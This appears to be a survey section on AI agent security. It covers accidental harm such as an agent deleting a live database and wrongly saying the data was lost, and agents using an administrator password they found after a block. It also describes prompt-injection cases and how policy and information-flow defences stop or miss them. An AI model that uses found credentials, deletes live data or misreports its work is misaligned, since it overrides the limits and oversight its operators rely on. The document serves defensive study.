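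*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) measured how often agents use credentials they happen to find. The researchers gave six small language models limited access to databases and left an administrator's password in one of the tables. Across 4,032 trials, agents used the password 24 times, mostly after the database blocked a change they tried to make.

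This overall rate is low partly because the agents seldom came across the password. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34. Two of the other models saw it in only two trials combined. Kaya and colleagues had planned a separate task to test this behaviour, but no agent found the password in any of its 288 trials. The figures above come from an analysis they added later and may not apply to larger models.

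### How often harm occurs without an attacker

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software. The agent later called this a "catastrophic failure" (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Kaya and colleagues report that the agent also told SaaStr's founder that the data could not be restored, but that Replit then restored it.

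*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the situation offline to investigate the cause. The agent has to repair a search function during a code freeze, and it can check the repair by running the project's tests with `make test`. The tests use the same database as the live product and recreate one of its tables, so running them erases 1,206 real records. A second version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

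Five current models erased the records in about half of their sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. A harness that checks only the command's text could not distinguish the two cases, but a rule that kept the agent away from the shared database could.

Wang and colleagues built 108 of these comparisons from 96 reported incidents. For each model, they estimated how much the suspected hazard increased the chance of harm:

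effect of the hazard = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it).

The hazards raised GPT-5.6-luna's rate of harm from 0.2% in sessions without the hazard (1 of 549) to 17.9% in sessions with it (64 of 357). Across the five models, the rate ranged from 18% to 33% with the hazard and never exceeded 1% without it.

These results show that the hazards can cause harm, but they are less reliable evidence of how the original incidents happened. Wang and colleagues did not have the companies' logs, and AI agents built the replications. When a different model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from the same records, the two versions agreed in only 6 cases on whether the harm recurred. Wang and colleagues say they reproduced 89% of the reported harms, but that figure includes replications that succeeded only with older models or only after the researchers revised the replication.

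The researchers also found that 62 of 72 reported incidents that caused real-world harm involved no attacker, and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and taking a serious action without a suitable limit or confirmation. By contrast, 76 of 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products were prompt injections.

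*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, separates real harm from demonstrations and counts the Replit deletion as real harm. The upload through Cowork's approved domain appears to have been a demonstration, because Anthropic learned of it through a vulnerability report and mentions no affected customer in its account.

But public reports probably understate theft. A company quickly notices when its database disappears, but copying files leaves the originals in place. Anthropic points out that the log of a successful theft may contain only an authorised request. The figures are therefore better evidence that accidents are common than that attacks are rare.

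Wang and colleagues also tested whether warnings could prevent the accidents. After each tool result, they added a note naming the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would erase the live database. These notes reduced harm for all five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of harm fell to 2%. With notes of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm still occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions. The models could often avoid the damage when told about the hazard, but someone has to know about it to write the warning.

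## What can policy languages for agents express?

Many developers write rules for their coding agents in a file called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which the harness passes to the model. The model usually follows these rules, but nothing forces it to. Crane's agent deleted PocketOS's database despite written safety rules. A policy language lets people write rules that software can check before each action, so that a rule applies whatever the model decides. This only helps with rules that the language can express.

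### What developers ask of their agents

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files of 64 popular GitHub projects as of 23 May 2026. The sample favoured AI-agent projects created after 2025 and excluded inactive projects and those with faked popularity. The 84 files contained 2,116 statements, each making one claim or setting one constraint. Of these, 1,361 (64%) were policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest described the project, for example its programming language. Policies made up none of the statements in one project's files and 97% in another's.

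Language models did most of the labelling. In two passes, they extracted each statement and labelled its type, its topic, what a check would have to observe to enforce it, and what other information the check would need. A script confirmed that the statements matched the original text and covered each whole file, and separate Claude and Codex agents cross-checked the results. Human annotators then reviewed 100 statements drawn from across the categories and confirmed the labels. If they found no errors, the overall error rate is probably below about 3%. But people shown a proposed label may accept one they would not have chosen themselves.

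The table shows what a check would have to observe to enforce the policies.

| What a check must observe | Share of policies | Example from the files |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| One event, such as a command or a connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
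| A history of events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

The second example concerns two ways of declaring a variable in JavaScript, and the third concerns changing a project's main version without review.

Zheng and colleagues call the last three groups, which make up 83% of the policies, "system-observable". A check in the operating system could enforce far fewer. ActPlane, the system they built to enforce such policies in the kernel, does not inspect file contents, so it could enforce at most the last two groups, or 45%.

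Policies that need a history are a minority, but 81% of the projects had at least one. Some require steps to happen in a certain order, like the rule about tests. Others link files, such as an instruction to update the documentation whenever the program's behaviour changes. Still others are checklists for releasing a new version.

Most policies also omit information needed to apply them. Only 26.4% of the 1,127 system-observable policies can be applied exactly as written. Another 64.2% require facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Of the policies that need a history, 95% also need project or task context.

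Zheng and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of rules can cover only the 26.4%. This seems too pessimistic. A developer who knows the project could write its test command into a rule and update the rule if the command changes. Only the 9.4% depend on something nobody can know before the task begins.

The study is also more informative about software development than about security. Many of the instructions are meant to make the agent write good code, and a company trying to protect its customers' money would write a different mix of rules.

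### How five policy languages differ

Researchers and companies have proposed several policy languages for agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) each introduce a new one. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, adapted Cedar, its existing language for access rules, for a service that became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents backed by NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies, uses an existing rule engine, Open Policy Agent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system whose rules are written in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases.

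| System | What a rule can refer to | Where software checks it | Who writes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The tool and its arguments | Between the agent and its tools | A language model, for each task; people can add fixed rules |
| AgentSpec | Anything a Python function can work out from the request and the agent's steps so far | In the agent's loop | Developers and users, or a language model |
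| Cedar at AWS | The user, the tool and its arguments | At a gateway in front of remote tools | Administrators, in Cedar or plain English |
| Open Policy Agent in OpenShell | The destination of a connection, or the details of a web request | At the sandbox's network boundary | Administrators and developers; the agent can propose additions |
| FORGE | The action, the people involved and the earlier events that may have influenced it | At tool calls and web requests | Developers, before the run; a language model can translate from plain English |

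#### Progent and AgentSpec

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. At first, the policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the language model that manages the policy proposes to allow reading emails and posting on Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes to limit posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

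The injection might also trick the model into adding such a rule. To prevent this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Any other change is an expansion, and needs approval from the user or from rules that the user has set. In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt injections that Zhao and colleagues also used for LACUNA, 6% of the updates were expansions.

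An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. This is possible because Progent's conditions are simple checks, such as comparing numbers, looking for a value in a list or matching a text pattern.

AgentSpec gives up this kind of comparison to gain flexibility. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, one rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is not a family member, and if so asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the model reconsider. The check is a Python function, so it can use almost any information, including the agent's earlier steps. But Turing showed that no program can always predict what another program will do, so no solver could reliably determine whether one set of AgentSpec rules is stricter than another. A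 reader also has to look at the code behind a name like `is_to_family_member` to know what the rule checks.

#### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Every Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and one rule forbidding a call overrides any number of rules permitting it. The gateway evaluates each rule separately. A rule can use the tool's inputs and user information from the login, but not what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Limitations* adds that Cedar can match text only with simple wildcards and that its decimal numbers are limited to four decimal places. The language is deliberately small, and AWS argues that this approach works at scale only if people can reason about the policies more easily than about the agent's behaviour.

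Cedar rules identify the user more easily than they identify the agent. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* reported that in December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents.

OpenShell works closer to the operating system. It restricts files with Landlock, system calls with seccomp, and network access at two levels with Open Policy Agent, according to Red Hat's announcement of a preview version for its customers. Rules at the connection level can refer to an internet address and port, and rules at the web-request level can also refer to the path, method and headers. The method indicates the kind of request, so a rule can let an agent read from a server (`GET`) but not delete anything there (`DELETE`).

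Rules at the web-request level would have helped in Cowork, where legitimate uploads and the attacker's went to the same address but used different secret keys. Such rules still cannot distinguish two requests that differ only in the data they carry.

An OpenShell sandbox starts with no outgoing access. When it refuses a connection, it reports the missing rule to the agent, which can propose that rule for a developer to approve. Developers can also let OpenShell approve low-risk proposals automatically after four checks. These look for access to certain internal addresses, new places where a program could use stored credentials, new kinds of request to servers where it already uses them, and traffic to such servers that OpenShell cannot inspect. Progent would send all of these proposals for approval, because they expand what the agent can do. OpenShell's checks need less human attention,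 but because they cover only internal addresses and credentials, they would not on their own catch a proposal to contact an attacker's server that accepts files without credentials.

#### FORGE

FORGE keeps a graph of the messages, tool calls and results in a run, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. FORGE cannot detect which parts of its input a model used, so it treats each output as depending on every message the model received. This makes FORGE unlikely to miss an influence, but it can also block actions that had nothing to do with any suspicious text the model received.

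With this graph, a rule can refer to the agent's history, which 16% of the policies in Zheng and colleagues' study require. Palumbo and colleagues used it with Copilot Chat, a coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code, to block the publication of code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Checking only whether the agent had ever run a scan would be weaker, since the agent might have changed the code afterwards.

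### One refund rule in two languages

Consider the rule "refunds above 100 dollars need approval" for an agent with a tool called `process_refund`. In Progent's notation, it takes two lines:

```
forbid process_refund when { 100 < amount }, fallback request user inspection
allow process_refund when { amount ≤ 100 }, fallback return "Refund refused"
```

Each line begins with its effect, `forbid` or `allow`, and the tool's name. The condition in braces refers to the tool's argument `amount`. The smaller number comes first because the notation has no "greater than" sign. The fallback is what happens instead of a blocked call, and in the first line Progent asks the user what to do. The second line is necessary because Progent blocks every call that no rule allows. The second line's fallback never runs because an `allow` rule blocks nothing.

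A version for FORGE could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :- Actions(a),
           is_tool(a, "process_refund"),
           tool_arg(a, "amount") > 100,
           not HasApproval(a).

HasApproval(a) :- DependsOn(a, e),
                  ManagerApproved(e, tool_arg(a, "order_id")).
```

Here `:-` means "if", commas mean "and", and `a` is the action the agent is about to take. The first rule denies unapproved refunds of more than 100 dollars. The second counts a refund as approved if it depends on an earlier event `e` in which a manager approved a refund for the same order. The developer would have to supply the facts about managers' approvals, for example from a tool that requires a manager's login. The example assumes that FORGE allows any action that no rule denies.

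The Progent version pauses to request approval, while the FORGE version checks whether somebody has already given it. If nobody has, FORGE blocks the refund and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can request approval and try again.

Progent's rule also does not specify who must approve. The approval request goes to the agent's user, who in a shop's customer-service chat could be the customer who wants the refund. The Datalog rule can require a manager's approval, but it is longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. If the developer forgot to compare the order numbers, a manager's approval of one refund would cover every later refund in the same conversation.

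Cedar has no verdict that means "ask first". An administrator could permit refunds up to 100 dollars and refuse larger ones, or permit larger ones only when a manager is logged in. Approving an individual refund would have to happen outside Cedar. Adding an `approved` argument to the tool would be unsafe, because the model fills in the arguments and could set it to "yes".

None of these versions would stop an agent from splitting a 150-dollar refund into two of 75 dollars. Progent and Cedar check each call against fixed conditions, so they would allow both refunds. FORGE has a record of the first refund, so a developer who anticipated this could add a rule against a second refund for the same order.

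### What the tests found

#### Progent

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injections, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

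In these tests, Progent accepted every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The comparison of old and new policies therefore blocked nothing, and attack rates were low because the language model wrote narrow policies. The first policy alone, which the model writes before it sees any outside text, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but this reviewer was more security-conscious than many users would be.

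#### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, including household robots. The robot benchmark has ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as those that would break something. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With handwritten rules, it carried out none in any category, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

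For coding agents, the researchers used 750 risky instructions of 25 types and wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. For two of the types, the rules flagged nothing because the agent had not written the flawed code the instruction asked for. Without those types, the rules flagged 91% of the programs. But the researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless, and a real user would have had to look at those too.

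AgentSpec also made a simulated self-driving car obey the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law or got stuck. Eight scenarios are too few to show how the rules would work in ordinary traffic, especially since an earlier project had written the rules for those same scenarios.

#### FORGE

Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Each of their five rounds had 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the comparison below, all the agents also received a reminder of the user's request after each set of tool results. The tool filter is a simple defence in which a language model chooses the tools for a task in advance and the agent can use only those.

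| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Reminder and tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Reminder and FORGE | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Out of 97 ordinary tasks, the agent completed about 81 with the reminder alone, 71 with the filter and 61 with FORGE. Most of the security gain came from the much simpler filter. FORGE reduced attacks further, but the agent completed ten fewer tasks than with the filter. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. Under a stricter policy from FIDES, a system that labels data by its source, the agent completed only 33.2% of the ordinary tasks.

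The results for Progent and FORGE are not directly comparable, even though both were tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases in one study and 25.2% in the other. Progent also excluded two attack tasks as unrealistic.

Enforcing rules improved the agents' average performance on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Zhao and colleagues also used for LACUNA. The benchmark gives the agent long written policies on matters such as cancellations and refunds, which Palumbo and colleagues translated into Datalog. They ran 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to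 81.0%.

FORGE's refusals come with explanations, which can help agents. If an agent tries to book luggage that the customer did not ask for, FORGE blocks the booking and the agent can correct it. But these tasks suit FORGE unusually well, because a complete written policy already existed and an agent had to follow it to succeed. A coding agent that receives a new and vaguely worded request has no such policy.

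FORGE also enforced an approval rule in a multi-agent system that answers questions about drug side effects. An agent needed a supervising agent's approval before it could read drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration. Palumbo and colleagues ran 15 trials with FORGE and 15 without, five for each of three questions. Agents read labels without approval 40 times in the trials without FORGE and never in the trials with it. They reached the correct answer in all 30 trials. FORGE raised the average time per trial from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to request approval and try again. The check itself typically took less than a millisecond on τ²-bench.

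### What a deterministic rule guarantees

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees". A check is deterministic if the same action and the same facts always lead to the same verdict. This is an advantage over instructions in a prompt, because persuasion can't change the verdict. According to Red Hat, banks and telecommunications companies have to show auditors that an agent could not reach certain data, and a low probability of access is not enough.

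But a deterministic check that gets a case wrong will get it wrong every time. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a fixed set of rules on 300 cases collected for the purpose. The rules gave the right verdict in 95.0% of the cases, and would make the same 15 mistakes if the test were run again.

Palumbo and colleagues say their guarantee requires FORGE to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect and to use facts that describe events accurately. They also assume that the policy expresses what the user wants. The same conditions apply to the other systems, and each condition can fail.

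#### Actions that never reach the check

AWS's gateway checks only the tool calls that pass through it. When Progent runs as a separate program that agents connect to, it cannot check tools built into the agent. FORGE does not detect network connections that an agent's code opens without using the web libraries FORGE monitors.

These gaps matter for an agent with a shell, which could write a script that contacts the refund service directly. If the script can use the service's credentials, no rule at the gateway will apply to the refund. The developer can prevent this by giving the credentials only to the gateway. OpenShell's network rules would still apply to the script, because they cover every connection that leaves the sandbox. But they check only the path, method and headers, so they could not enforce the 100-dollar limit if the amount were in the request body.

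An agent can also cause harm without calling a tool. In the tests of FORGE with the reminder, the attacks that still had an effect involved the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for the same omission. Shi and colleagues acknowledge it, and also exclude attacks that stay within what the task requires, such as tricking an agent into choosing the attacker's product from several valid options.

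#### Rules that do not express the intention

Even short rules can be wrong. An example rule in AWS's documentation is meant to limit refunds to "$500 or less" but permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless and easy to fix, but a similar one in a rule that forbids something could let a harmful action through.

Administrators can also describe a rule in plain English and have AWS's service write it in Cedar. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives the example "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars", which is hard to misinterpret. Vaguer instructions are harder to turn into rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's model o1 write rules for the household robot. Given an instruction against pouring liquids where this would do damage, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.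 Another of its rules did not classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. For coding agents, o1's rules caught 87% of the risky programs, but some protected only the sensitive files named in its examples, not similar ones.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that Progent's guarantees likewise depend on correct and complete rules, and that an attacker's text might cause its update mechanism to relax them. Progent formally guarantees only that the policy never expands without approval. The first policy may already be too broad, and a user may approve an expansion that an attacker wanted.

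FORGE fixes the policy in advance to avoid updating it during a run. Palumbo and colleagues accept that it therefore cannot adapt to a new kind of task. When a language model has translated the rules from plain English, they suggest checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements, but neither check can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

#### Facts that are really judgements

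Some rules apply a deterministic test to an estimate that can be wrong. AWS lets a Cedar rule use the result of a separate content filter, which scores a request from 0 to 1. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how the rule then compares the score with a threshold.

FORGE's airline rules depend on judgements too. One blocks a booking with luggage unless the customer asked for luggage, and another uses the customer's stated reason for cancelling. FORGE must extract these facts from a conversation in ordinary English. If it extracts one incorrectly, it will apply a correct rule to a false fact, and Datalog cannot detect the error.

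## Can tracking the flow of data close the gap?

Information-flow control avoids many of the judgements about meaning that FORGE's rules depend on. It labels each piece of data by its source, keeps the label attached when programs copy or combine the data, and restricts where labelled data may go. A check can use the label to restrict text from a stranger's web page without having to detect whether the text is malicious.

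Labels also let a check take into account what data an action involves. For example, it can distinguish an upload of a public price list from an upload of customer records to the same host. In the Brown researchers' example, a secrecy label on the old configuration file would have passed to the copy, and a check could have stopped the agent from publishing the key.

### How labels combine

Each value x has a secrecy label C(x) and a trust label I(x), where I stands for integrity. In the simplest version, secrecy is 0 for public data and 1 for private data. Trust is 0 for data that an outsider could have written and 1 for data from a trusted source. If a program computes z from x and y, then

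C(z) = max(C(x), C(y)) and I(z) = min(I(x), I(y)).

The result is as secret as the most secret input and only as trusted as the least trusted one.

A destination d, such as an email tool, has two limits. C(d) is the highest secrecy it may receive, and I(d) is the lowest trust it accepts. The value x may go to d only if

C(x) ≤ C(d) and I(x) ≥ I(d).

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the secrecy condition to Bell and LaPadula (1973) and the trust condition to Biba (1977).

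Labels can also list the people who may read a text. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both. Trust labels can list everyone who might have written part of a text, and this list grows when texts are combined.

### An email based on a private file and a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a private budget with the prices on a supplier's web page and email the comparison to Ana, a colleague who is allowed to see the budget.

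| Data | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The request, including Ana's address | 0 | 1 |
| The budget | 1 | 1 |
| The web page | 0 | 0 |
| The draft comparison | max(0, 1, 0) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 |

The developer lets emails to colleagues contain private text, so those emails have a secrecy limit of 1. Emails to outsiders have a limit of 0. The body of an email may have a trust of 0, but the recipient's address must have a trust of 1, because an attacker should not choose who receives the email. The email to Ana passes every check.

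Suppose the web page contains a hidden instruction to send the budget to the supplier. An address taken from the page has a trust of 0, so the check rejects it. Even if the user had typed the supplier's address, the check would still block the draft, because its secrecy of 1 exceeds the limit for outsiders.

This example assumes that the software can track where each value came from. With a language model, the safe assumption is that everything in the input influenced the output, which is what FORGE assumes. So once an ordinary agent has read the web page, everything it writes has a trust of 0, including Ana's address in the next tool call. The systems below are designed to avoid this.

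### CaMeL plans before it reads

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses actions without seeing untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text without having any tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how CaMeL works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. In the example, the program would read the budget, fetch the web page, extract the prices and email a comparison to Ana.
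2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the tools' results in variables. The privileged model does not see their contents.
3. When the program has to interpret ordinary text, such as the supplier's page, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from, which other values it depends on and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against the tool's security policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

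CaMeL calls the information in step 4 "capabilities", although these are records about data, whereas Hardy's capabilities give a program authority to act.

Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step to the program. An injection in the supplier's page might make the quarantined model report a false price, but it cannot add a step that emails the supplier. The policies are needed to stop attacks that change a value in a planned call, such as the account number in a payment.

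Planning first is enough to stop many attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file access that a plan for the user's task would never include. In the other 47, the plan could also serve the attacker, so stopping the attack may require a check on the data.

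### FIDES hides data while the agent works

CaMeL's fixed plan is a disadvantage when the agent's next step depends on the contents of a document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual loop, so the model can choose each action after seeing the previous result.

FIDES labels the conversation as a whole. If part of a tool's result would make the conversation less trusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For an email, the model might see the date but not the body. The model can pass the variable to another tool without opening it, or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later actions such as payments.

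The isolated model's answer goes into a new variable with the same restrictions. FIDES can relax those restrictions if the answer has a limited format. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. Suppose a user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. A policy can let the main model see whether there is a request. The isolated model then extracts the details into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool without the main model reading it. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but cannot use that answer to give the main model new instructions.

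FIDES prevents direct copying of secrets, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accepted this because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL tries to track such indirect leaks, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses some. For example, when a secret causes a program to skip a step, CaMeL does not label what the skipped step reveals. Garby and colleagues' system has a computer-checked proof that covers these cases, though an observer might still learn something from whether a program finishes.

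### SPA keeps labels on stored results

Many agents save results for later requests, which gives an attack more time to work. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent saved the number without its label, nothing shows that the number came from an outsider.

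SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description of what the value represents. On Tuesday, the planning model receives only the description. If its plan uses the invoice, SPA retrieves the value with Monday's label, and a payment tool that requires trusted input will reject the account number.

Like CaMeL, SPA plans before it reads, but it replaces Python with a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query an isolated model, show something to the user, choose between branches, and repeat steps. SPA can therefore work out the labels and check the whole plan before any tool runs. Steps inside a branch also inherit the label of the condition that selects it. If a tool call breaks a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan and does not ask the model for another, because an attacker could exploit repeated attempts.

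### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows how each system performed with and without its label checks. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, and the CaMeL figures come from Garby and colleagues' tests on the banking tasks.

| System and model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks |
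|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 38% | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 29% | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 |

Without any defence, the GPT-4o agent completed 84% of the tasks, and 152 attacks succeeded. Separating planning from reading prevented most attacks even with the checks off. Turning the checks on stopped the rest, but the agents then completed far fewer tasks.

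AgentDojo may understate the value of the checks because, as Girrens and Wang note, the attack they used is a weak test of malicious data that has no effect until a later request. On the other hand, FIDES had an advantage because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, whereas real developers have to guess where attacks will come from.

CaMeL's results vary widely between tests. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) quotes earlier figures for CaMeL with o4-mini-high, which completed 63% to 81% of tasks, depending on the group, with one successful attack in 963 trials. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

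CaMeL seems to lower success rates less for stronger models. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues tested teams of agents on industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL without its policies. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, CaMeL reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so this test could not show any benefit for that model. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

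Most of the failures on ordinary tasks occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Planning in advance is harder for long tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) report in *KAIROS* that defences with fixed plans completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

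The designs also add overhead. Each query to FIDES's isolated model adds a turn, which uses more time and tokens, though Costa and colleagues did not optimise this. Developers using CaMeL must describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to handle that output without access to it.

### Labels spread until little is permitted

Combining data can only make its labels more restrictive. Suppose 10% of a company's documents are labeled untrusted because they contain text from outsiders. A summary of ten documents chosen at random is labeled trusted only if all ten are, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

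The problem is worse when a whole conversation shares one label, because a single untrusted email then affects every later action. Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent without hiding any data. Its success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. With FIDES's variables, the rates were 52.5% on banking tasks and 47.6% on Slack tasks.

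More precise labels can recover some of the loss. A mail server can often verify a sender's address, for example, so the address can be trusted even if the message cannot. Limits can also differ between a tool's inputs, as they did for the email to Ana. SPA sets one trust limit per tool, so it would have to either reject that email or also accept an address taken from the web page. SPA's checks rejected about 53% of its AgentDojo runs, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate limit for each input.

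Tracking data more precisely does not help when the task itself requires the forbidden flow. If a user asks an agent to read a bill and pay it, the account number has to come from an outsider.

### Someone must decide when to remove a label

To allow such a payment, someone has to mark the account number as trusted, a step called endorsement. The corresponding step for secrecy is declassification, such as approving a private report for publication.

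The user could make these decisions, but frequent requests would cause approval fatigue. Software could also raise a document's trust label after scanning it for prompt injections. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on imperfect detectors can weaken the guarantee.

In Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, the planning model writes endorsements into the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an injection cannot add one. On the banking tasks, endorsement raised the number of successful runs out of 48 from 30 to 36 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 26 to 31 with MiMo-v2.5. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the results, but some tasks are impossible without endorsement.

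Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori would have blocked both attacks, but it would also have blocked the agent from paying a genuine bill.

### Labels can be lost outside the harness

Labels protect data only while the software keeps track of the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary to a colleague. The coordinator included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which treated all its instructions as trusted. An injection from the database therefore reached the third agent's privileged model, which added an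 email to an outside address.

The proposed remedy is to send instructions and data separately, and to keep records of where data came from as it moves between agents. With this change, none of the attacks in the AgentDojo tests succeeded.

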